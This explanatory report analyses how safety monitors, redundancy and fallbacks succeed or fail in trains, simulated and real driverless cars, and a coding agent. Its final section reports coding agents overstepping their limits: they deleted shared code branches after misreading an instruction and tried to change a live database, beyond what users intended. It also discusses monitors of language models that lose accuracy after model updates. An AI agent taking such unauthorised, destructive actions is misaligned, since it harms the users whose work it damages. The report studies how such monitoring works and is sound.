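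Gleirscher and colleagues consider bad weather as a common cause of failure across channels. They expect at least one channel in a module to detect when fog blanks out its images or a sandstorm turns them into noise, and the train then stops. Dusk or light rain could be harder to handle, because the cameras would still produce normal-looking images in which some obstacles are nearly invisible.

### Testing the channels for independence

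The paper proposes a statistical test of whether two channels evaluate images similarly. For each test image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision and marks them on a grid of zeros and ones. A chi-squared test then measures how far the observed counts of coinciding marks differ from those expected if the two series of grids were unrelated. If the test indicates dependence, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, they multiply the channels' miss rates.

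That last step does not follow, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss the grey object on the ballast. Two good detectors should also both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could indicate dependence between channels that rarely miss anything together. Nor does a chi-squared test that finds no dependence prove independence, since the dependence may be too weak to detect in the sample.

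Counting shared misses would be more direct. In 100,000 obstacle images, two independent channels with 4% miss rates should both miss about 160, and a much higher count would show that they are not independent. But across all three modules, the target allows only 1.2 shared misses per million obstacles. To show this with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 2.5 million independent obstacle images with no shared misses. One train meeting two obstacles a day would take about 3,400 years to encounter that many. This would also mean testing the whole system directly, which multiplying the miss rates was meant to avoid.

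Butler and Finelli make the same objection to redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when failure rates are extremely low, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a safety argument only for random hardware faults, so they rely on ANSI/UL 4600. This newer standard for autonomous products takes errors from imperfect training into account but sets no such numerical limits.

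### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of the assumption is Knight and Leveson's experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

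The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight failed together.

Some groups of programs had failures that overlapped far more than the average. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed in all of those cases. A third program, also from California, failed 97 times, including 94 times when the other two also failed. If the programs had failed independently, all three would have failed together about 0.00003 times in a million cases. The 94 shared failures were 10% of all failures of the least reliable of the three, compared with the 0.075% that the train design can tolerate. Many other pairs shared no failures.

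The students had often made similar mistakes in geometry. For example, several programs that checked whether three points lay on a straight line overlooked one possible arrangement of the points. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may provide less reliability than it would if the programs failed independently, and they warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of redundant software criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of making inaccurate statements.

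*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Using different models, tools and programming languages, the researchers obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even when they were written in different languages.

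Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs by majority vote, the average failure rate fell from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen to about 0.3 per million.

The train's channels could share fewer mistakes than these programs, because a neural network and a conventional algorithm work differently. But all the channels use camera images of the same scene. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar or laser sensors, which would be more likely to detect an object that is hard to see in a camera image.

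### What the voting costs in false alarms

The risk model covers only obstacles and degraded images, not clear track, so it gives no false alarm rate. A channel that wrongly sees an obstacle makes its module report one, and if the other modules report none, the train brakes. If each of six independent channels made this error in 1% of its decisions about clear track, the chance of a needless stop would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6% per decision. At one decision a minute, the train would stop about 3.5 times an hour.

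Other voting rules would cause fewer stops but miss more obstacles. The table assumes independent channels that each miss 4% of obstacles and raise false alarms on 1% of clear-track decisions.

| When the train brakes | Missed obstacles | Hazard rate per hour | False alarms per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single channel reports an obstacle | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 1% |
| A single module reports an obstacle | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0% |
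| At least two of three modules report one | 0.0008% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12% |
| At least one of three modules reports one | 0.0000004% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.9% |

A majority vote would cut false alarms by a factor of 50, but the hazard rate would be six times the limit. Errors shared between channels reduce false alarms but increase missed obstacles. If all six channels always made the same false alarms, the train would stop on only 1% of decisions, but if they always missed the same obstacles, it would miss 4% of them.

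Under the paper's voting rule, limiting needless stops to one in 100 hours would require each channel to raise a false alarm on at most about one decision in 36,000. Developers could achieve this by raising the channels' alarm thresholds, but that might increase the 4% miss rate.

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*) found in simulations of a shunting yard that false alarms can bring a train to a standstill. They used a neural network to recognise signals and ran 500 simulations for each setting. The network often detected stop signals that did not exist, and without a further check, the train stopped at the first false signal in every run. All the runs counted as safe, but the train covered only 6 units of distance on average.

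The researchers then added a program that checked each detected signal for expected features, such as its outline. It rejected all the false detections, and the average distance rose to 221 units. The program also rejected some real stop signals, much as SMIRK's monitor rejected real pedestrians, and only 63% of the runs were safe. When the researchers used a map of signal positions instead, the average distance was 248 units and 83% of the runs were safe.

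### Tests on real tracks in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests do not yet provide the miss rates that the calculation needs. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) reports that the success of driverless metros has been hard to repeat on open main lines, and that European railway standards offer no concrete path for approving machine learning. In a small test, the researchers trained a detector on a public set of railway images, and it found none of the signals 400 metres away. A British train at 125 mph covers that distance in about seven seconds. The training images were often low-resolution and meant mainly for detecting obstacles and track, so the result is weak evidence of how a detector built for distant signals would perform.

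The study of the shunting locomotive covered 56 test cases. Even if a detector made no errors in 56 independent encounters with obstacles, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be 5.2%, too high to confirm the 4% assumed for a single channel.

*Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of a camera system beside a track in a forested area. A motion sensor triggered the system 97 times, and the system classified every event correctly. The 77 dangerous events included people, elephants and fallen branches, and the other 20 events were safe. With no false alarms in 20 safe events, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate is 14%. The miss rate is unknown because the test counted only events that triggered the sensor.

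*Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026), by another group, describes work on recognising a collision after it has happened, which matters on a train with no driver to notice the impact. The freight operator Havelländische Eisenbahn provided a test track. Such a system could reveal obstacles that all the cameras had missed, though it could not prevent the first collision.

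## A simulated car whose driver is retrained while its monitor stays the same

Multiplying separately measured rates can mislead even with a single monitor, because retraining the watched system may change both the hazard rate and the monitor's miss rate. Makers of self-driving cars retrain often, using data from their fleets. They would save a lot of testing if they could measure a monitor's coverage once and reuse the figure for every later version of the driving software.

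In an experiment presented at the SAFECOMP conference in 2022, Terrosi and colleagues trained the driver of a simulated car while keeping the car's emergency-braking monitor the same. The monitor's coverage fell, and one version of the driver that drove more safely by itself made the car as a whole less safe.

### The driver, the monitor and the test runs

The car drove in CARLA 0.8.4, an open-source simulator of city traffic. Its driver, called the controller, was a single neural network that learned by trial and error to turn sensor data into driving commands. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5.

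The monitor used no machine learning. It had its own laser scanner, which the controller did not use, and compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object. When the car came too close to stop in time, the monitor triggered emergency braking.

Each version of the controller drove the same 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The easiest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

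The researchers ran each trip without the monitor and recorded every command. They then replayed the trip with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, a false alarm early in the trip could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. They calculated coverage as the share of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented.

At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in two seconds. A monitor that could brake earlier might have prevented more crashes, so the measured coverage may be somewhat low.

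### A safer controller in a less safe car

The table shows averages over the four levels of traffic.

| Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| C2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| C3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| C4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| C5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

The monitor reduced crashes for every version, although under the replay method it could not cause any. Without the monitor, C5 crashed 31% less often than C2, but with it C5 crashed 13% more often. This reversal appeared at all four traffic levels. It was largest with twice as many vehicles, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor and 18% more often with it.

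C3 and C4 were worse than C2 both with and without the monitor. A manufacturer that released a new version only when it drove better without the monitor would have skipped them and gone straight from C2 to C5, which would have increased crashes. Multiplying C5's crash rate by the miss rate measured with C2 would have given a prediction of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual figure.

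The false alarm rate also changed between C1 and C5. It doubled from 0.4% to 0.8% of frames at the two levels with extra vehicles but hardly changed at the other two. At ten frames a second, 0.8% is about 290 frames an hour.

### Why coverage depends on the controller

Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rates at which the controller gets into different kinds of hazard, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the shares of each kind that the monitor misses. Then

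crash rate = r₁m₁ + r₂m₂ + …

miss rate = crash rate / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Training the controller changes the rates r at which each kind of hazard occurs, so the overall miss rate can change even if the monitor handles each kind as before. Coverage therefore depends on both the controller and the monitor.

Suppose a car encounters 10 hazards per 1,000 hours. Nine are stationary obstacles, which the monitor always catches, and one is a vehicle cutting in from the side, which it always misses. Coverage is 90%, and there is one crash per 1,000 hours. Training then teaches the controller to avoid eight of the nine stationary obstacles. Coverage drops to 50% because the monitor misses one of the two remaining hazards, but there is still one crash per 1,000 hours, since removing hazards cannot increase crashes.

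Crashes increase only if training also adds hazards that the monitor handles badly. If hazards fall from 10 to 2 per 1,000 hours while coverage falls from 90% to 40%, then

crashes before = 10 × 0.1 = 1 per 1,000 hours

crashes after = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per 1,000 hours

After retraining, the controller gets into a fifth as many hazards, but the car crashes 20% more often. If the monitor still missed only 10% of hazards, the new rate of 2 hazards per 1,000 hours would lead to 0.2 crashes per 1,000 hours, a sixth of the true rate.

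In the simulated car, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.45 to 0.24 per kilometre between C2 and C5, while those it could not prevent rose from 0.15 to 0.17. Terrosi and colleagues illustrate such a case with a diagram in which training removes hazards that the monitor would have handled and adds others that it cannot handle. They do not break the crashes down by type, so it is unclear what C5 had started to do wrong.

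Before this experiment, *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) had given a theoretical analysis of programs that check the results of other programs. In one example, a program calculates the sine of a number x between 0 and 2, and a checker rejects any result that is above 1 or noticeably larger than x. The checker catches many results that are too high but none that are too low. Its coverage, the share of errors it catches, is 100% for a version of the program whose wrong results are all above 1. If a programmer fixes those errors but introduces others that make results too low, coverage falls to 0%, although the checker has not changed. Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage cannot be defined without specifying the program being checked, and that changing that program can in principle move coverage to any value between 0% and 100%.

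They identify one kind of improvement that is certain to do no harm, in which the new version correctly handles every situation the old one did, and more. A developer can rarely show this for a retrained neural network, because training adjusts the whole network and can make it worse at situations it used to handle.

### Reusing a miss rate after a software update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. In the worked example, engineers would need to see the monitor detect 29 hazards in a row to show with 95% confidence that it still misses at most 10% of them. The updated car gets into only 2 hazards per 1,000 hours, so 29 hazards would take about 14,500 hours to arise, compared with 2,900 hours with the old controller. Testing the whole car directly would take only slightly longer, since about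 15,000 hours without a crash would show that it has at most 0.2 crashes per 1,000 hours.

Staging hazards in a simulator is faster, but they must be the kinds of hazards the new controller gets into, which can only be learned by driving with it. A developer could instead measure the miss rate for each kind of hazard and, after an update, count only how often each kind occurs. This works if every new hazard is of a known kind and is no harder to handle than earlier hazards of that kind.

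A weaker claim needs less testing. About 3,000 hours without a crash would show that the updated car crashes at most once per 1,000 hours, as it did before the update. The developer could also assume that the monitor prevents no crashes. The crash rate would then be at most the new controller's hazard rate of 2 per 1,000 hours, provided that needless braking causes no crashes.

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to calculate whether the old version's safe driving can shorten the new version's test. An assessor states a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which version A of a car has to drive 69 million miles without a fatal accident to support a safety claim. Version B then needs about 170 million miles to support the same claim, even though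 A has already driven its 69 million and the assessor is 80% sure that B is safer. B needs more because the assessor started with strong confidence that A met an even stricter target, but has only the weaker belief about B. If the assessor were certain that B was safer, all of A's miles would count for B as well.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a car whose software stays the same while the season changes. Given 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work. The simulated car shows one reason updates are harder. A developer who knew only that C5 drove better than C2 would have confidently drawn a false conclusion about the whole car.

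Manufacturers can limit the harm from such a mistake by releasing updates gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, which limits the risk early on while safe operation builds up evidence to support the next stage.

### How far the result extends

The simulated car drove very badly. Even C5 crashed once every 2.4 kilometres without the monitor and once every 5.7 kilometres with it. Terrosi and colleagues chose such an immature car because a good one would have crashed too rarely to provide data. They argue that a safety case cannot assume such reversals never happen, but they do not claim that reversals are common or that the percentages apply to real cars.

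The study also covers only one network design, one training sequence and one monitor, and it gives no confidence intervals. If all 2,400 trips of each version had ended in a crash and the crashes were independent, the 95% interval for the 13% increase would be roughly 2% to 25%. With fewer crashes, the interval would be wider. Chance is much less likely to explain the drop in coverage from 75% to 58%.

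Earlier results from the project were less striking. In slides from February 2021, Terrosi and colleagues reported that coverage for C1 to C5 was 75%, 82%, 75%, 77% and 74%. Combined with the crash rates in the table, which may come from different runs, these figures would make the cars with C2 and C5 almost equally safe.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with another car, but a study of robot arms suggests that coverage does not always fall as the watched system gets safer. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, added the same safety filter to three robot policies in simulation. The filter simulates the next half second and looks for a safer movement if the planned one would break a rule, for example by pushing the wrong object. It reduced unsafe runs from 29.5% to 6.0% for one policy and from 59.6% to 36.6% for another, preventing 80% and 39% of them respectively. The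 filter worked better on the safer policy, but these were separate policies, not successive versions of one.

Updating a system can also make a monitor that reads its internal signals less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple monitors on the internal activity of two small language models, then updated the models without changing the monitors. Compressing a model reduced a monitor's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Further training did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one monitor in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

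The cause was different in the car, whose monitor had its own sensor. Further training had shifted the language models' internal signals, so the monitors misread them. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 monitors that needed it by mapping the new signals back onto the old ones, which required no labelled examples. But Duan used the same test prompts before and after each update. A repaired monitor could still lose coverage in service if the updated model made new kinds of mistake.

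## Driverless cars that braked too late or stopped in the wrong place

Cars on public roads crash far less often than the simulated car did, but official and company accounts describe some incidents in detail. In the three incidents below, involving Uber, Cruise and Waymo, the software detected something out of the ordinary, and the harm came from when or how the car responded.

### A pedestrian whom Uber's software never recognised

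On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

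| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
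| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

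Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate that she was moving, so it often predicted that she would stay still. It treated every unknown object as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The emergency came 4.4 seconds after the first detection.

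The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Gentle braking, at a steady 2.7 m/s², would have stopped it within that distance. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s².

### What the one-second delay cost

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s², or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. When the software detected one, it delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator during that second. SMIRK's monitor cancels braking for objects that look unfamiliar, whereas Uber's software delayed braking in every emergency.

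Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars in self-driving mode 25 times, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these collisions.

A delay removes false alarms that last only a moment, but it also causes misses by making some true alarms too late to help. In the earlier worked example, a machine gets into 0.001 unsafe situations an hour and raises 0.1 false alarms an hour, of which one in 10,000 does harm. Suppose a delay removes 90% of the false alarms but makes the response too late in another 10% of unsafe situations. It prevents 0.09 × 0.0001 = 0.000009 dangerous events an hour but adds 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 an hour, about eleven times as many.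 The delay would be worthwhile only if more than one false alarm in 900 did harm.

Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little in Tempe, because the car was also designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, once the delay ended, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which braking within those limits could no longer prevent a collision, so such braking could be enough after the one-second delay only if the situation had changed, for example because the pedestrian had walked on. Without the delay, the operator would have heard the alert 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2.

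Together, the two rules prevented braking that could have made the crash less severe. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Constant braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 18 mph, but Uber's limit on how fast braking could increase would have kept the impact speed above 30 mph. Local police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it covered while the brakes took effect.

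The Volvo had its own emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off when it was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its brake would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software detected an emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down was often enough, because it gave her time to walk out of the way. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so the real brake might have done worse.

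Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies in which its software did not brake. But the operator spent 34% of the driving time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors, and found that preventing the software from braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

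After the crash, Uber let its cars brake at the permitted maximum to soften a collision, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and left Volvo's emergency brake switched on. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to Uber, the new software would have recognised the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Most of that gain comes from better recognition, since removing a one-second delay can bring braking forward by at most one second.

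### A Cruise car that pulled over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes and found that the Cruise car could not have predicted the first collision (Carrier Management, 2024). The car slowed slightly just before it hit the woman, ran over her with its left wheel and came to a halt.

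The car could have stayed where it was. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), it pulled over because its software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise acknowledged in its own statement that the car dragged the woman forward about 20 feet (6 metres).

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes two further errors. The software had the car's location wrong and did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had little to gain by moving. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

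Pulling over makes sense after a light side collision, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. It is dangerous when someone may be under the car. Choosing a fallback is thus a classification task of its own, with its own error rate, and a correct alarm can still lead to harm. The two-term formula covers missed hazards and needless fallbacks, so this case needs a third term:

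rate of unsafe situations × coverage × chance that the fallback fails or does harm

In the worked example, coverage is 99%. If the fallback fails or does harm in 1% of the unsafe situations that the monitor detects, the third term is 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.00001 dangerous events an hour. That is about as much as missed hazards or false alarms contribute. The study of the simulated car counted every detected hazard that still ended in a crash as a miss, which includes most such cases without a separate term. But it ended each trip at the first crash, so a test like it would not record what the Cruise car did after the collision.

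California's Department of Motor Vehicles claimed that Cruise showed it a video of the incident that left out the dragging, according to Luu's abridged version of the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report to Cruise's board. The department suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October 2023.

The chance that a fallback does harm also depends on what triggered it. A developer could record thousands of safe pull-overs after minor faults and still know little about pulling over after hitting a person. Suppose that dragging someone does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane. To minimize expected harm, a car with calibrated probabilities should then stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is under it exceeds about 1 in 1,000. According to Exponent, the software had correctly tracked the pedestrian before the impact, so once the car had struck something and lost track of her, the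 chance that she was under it was surely above that threshold. According to the Cruise report, as quoted by IoT World Today, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

### Waymo cars that waited for an answer

Stopping in place would have been safe for the Cruise car, but when many of Waymo's driverless taxis did it at once, they blocked streets. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco, which affected 130,000 customers at one point, switched off traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

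Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the stoppage. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but the power cut led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

A request for confirmation is an alarm, and waiting for the answer is the fallback. The alarm is false if the car would have crossed safely on its own. Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, the share that were unnecessary or the length of the delays, but a hypothetical example shows how a backlog can grow.

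Suppose that 1,000 cars each make one request every ten hours, and that the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. The fleet then makes about 100 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the staff will practically never face more than 600 in an hour. If a power cut raises the rate to two requests an hour for every moving car, the queue grows until only 300 cars are moving, since those 300 make the 600 requests an hour that the staff can answer. The other 700 are stopped, and each waits about 70 minutes (700/600 hours).

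Ten such hours in a year would raise the annual average from 100 requests an hour to at most 102, so a developer who planned staffing from the average would see no reason to hire anyone.

Weaker common causes, such as a large public event, can matter too. Let v be the variance of one car's hourly requests and ρ the correlation between any two cars. For a fleet of n cars,

variance of the total = n × v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

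With a correlation of only 0.01, the factor in brackets is about 1.5 for 50 cars and 11 for 1,000. A procedure that works for a small fleet can therefore fail when the fleet grows, even if each car behaves as before. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation procedure early in its deployment and that the procedure worked in smaller power cuts. The company says it is now adapting the procedure to the fleet's current size.

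Each false alarm can also do more harm when many happen at once. Dozens of cars stopped on main roads can hold up an ambulance, while a single car waiting on a quiet street is a nuisance. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. This would be difficult for an operator who handles each car separately. In the two-term formula, the chance that a needless fallback does harm would have to rise with the number of cars already stopped.

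### What Waymo changed, and what happened in 2026

During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet software updates with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

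Information about power cuts can reduce false alarms without changing the threshold used on ordinary days. Suppose one traffic light in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and the software wrongly classifies one working light in 10,000 as dark. Only about half of the lights that appear dark to the car really are, so it makes sense to ask a person. If a power cut darkens a third of the lights, more than 99.9% of those that appear dark really are, so asking a person to confirm that a light is dark adds little.

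The other traffic at the junction is still a risk, and a car that requests confirmation less often may make mistakes that a person would have prevented. The 7,000 successful crossings don't measure that risk, because Waymo does not say how often a person had confirmed the car's decision.

Waymo's cars caused further congestion in 2026. After gridlock on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for stricter rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). On 18 November, several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service that day (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

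Five days later, before the next storms arrived, the company stopped all service in the city indefinitely from 4 a.m. (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Keeping cars in a depot prevents them from blocking flooded streets, but it leaves riders with no service. It also depends on a forecast, and power cuts often come without one.

No regulator appears to have published findings on the December stoppage. In a separate matter, California's DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways in November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

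### A US rule that tests for both errors

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which will require automatic emergency braking in new cars and other light vehicles in the United States. The agency estimated in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year. About 90% of new light vehicles already had some form of automatic braking in 2022, but the industry's voluntary commitment covered only low speeds.

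The rule requires tests for both failure to brake when necessary and braking when unnecessary. The table is based on the legal text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, except for the last row, which comes from *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a page by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems.

| Situation | Test conditions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
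| Stopped vehicle ahead | 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g | Both vehicles at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 metres apart | No contact |
| Pedestrian | Adult and child mannequins, in daylight and darkness | No contact |
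| Steel plate lying on the road | 2.4 by 3.7 metres, 25 mm thick | Automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g |
| Two vehicles beside the car's path | The car passes between them | Automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g |

All tests take place on a dry, even surface without rain or fog, with clean sensors and no bridges or signs overhead, so a pass is evidence of how the car performs in good conditions. The darkness tests are demanding, however, with at most 0.2 lux of surrounding light.

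The rule requires automatic braking for pedestrians at speeds up to 73 km/h, which covers the Tempe car's speed of about 70 km/h. It also requires a warning to the driver, which Uber's software withheld for a second. The rule does not forbid such a delay, but a delay makes the no-contact tests harder to pass. A car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 80 km/h and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 35 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 1.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit the vehicle. With a one-second delay, it would have to detect the danger at least 2.6 seconds before.

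The two tests for needless braking are much weaker evidence than the tests for missed hazards, because many things on ordinary roads could cause a false alarm. A car that never brakes for a steel plate may still brake for a shadow or a bridge. Showing that it rarely does so would take a long test drive on real roads, as in the emergency-brake example from ISO 21448. A manufacturer could lower its alarm threshold to pass the nighttime pedestrian tests, cause more needless braking on the road, and still pass both tests for needless braking.

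With a few exceptions, such as for police vehicles and towing, the rule bans controls that switch the system off. This keeps the system on even when false alarms annoy drivers, but it also makes the false alarm rate more important.

Manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule, and small ones have a year longer. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on needless braking and its risks. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the postponement an "unnecessary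 delay" that endangers road users. A court challenge to the rule was on hold when the law firm Nelson Mullins reviewed it in 2026.

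## A coding agent whose actions are screened by a classifier

Waymo's cars blocked streets because people could not answer their requests quickly enough, but people can also answer requests for approval too quickly. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer before each command or change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that people stop reviewing them closely over time.

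In March 2026 Anthropic described an alternative called auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. An action counts as unsafe if it is dangerous and goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier blocks any action it flags as unsafe, and an unsafe action that it misses will run. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository. In another, an agent tried to change a live database. In both cases the agent was working on the user's task but took a step the user had not intended.

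### Which actions reach the classifier

Most actions never reach it. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's current documentation, sets out a fixed order.

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow or forbid particular commands, or make the agent ask. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any program run.
2. The agent may read files and edit those in the project folder without review, with some exceptions. Anthropic's reason for exempting edits is that developers can check them with version control, which records every change to a file.
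3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

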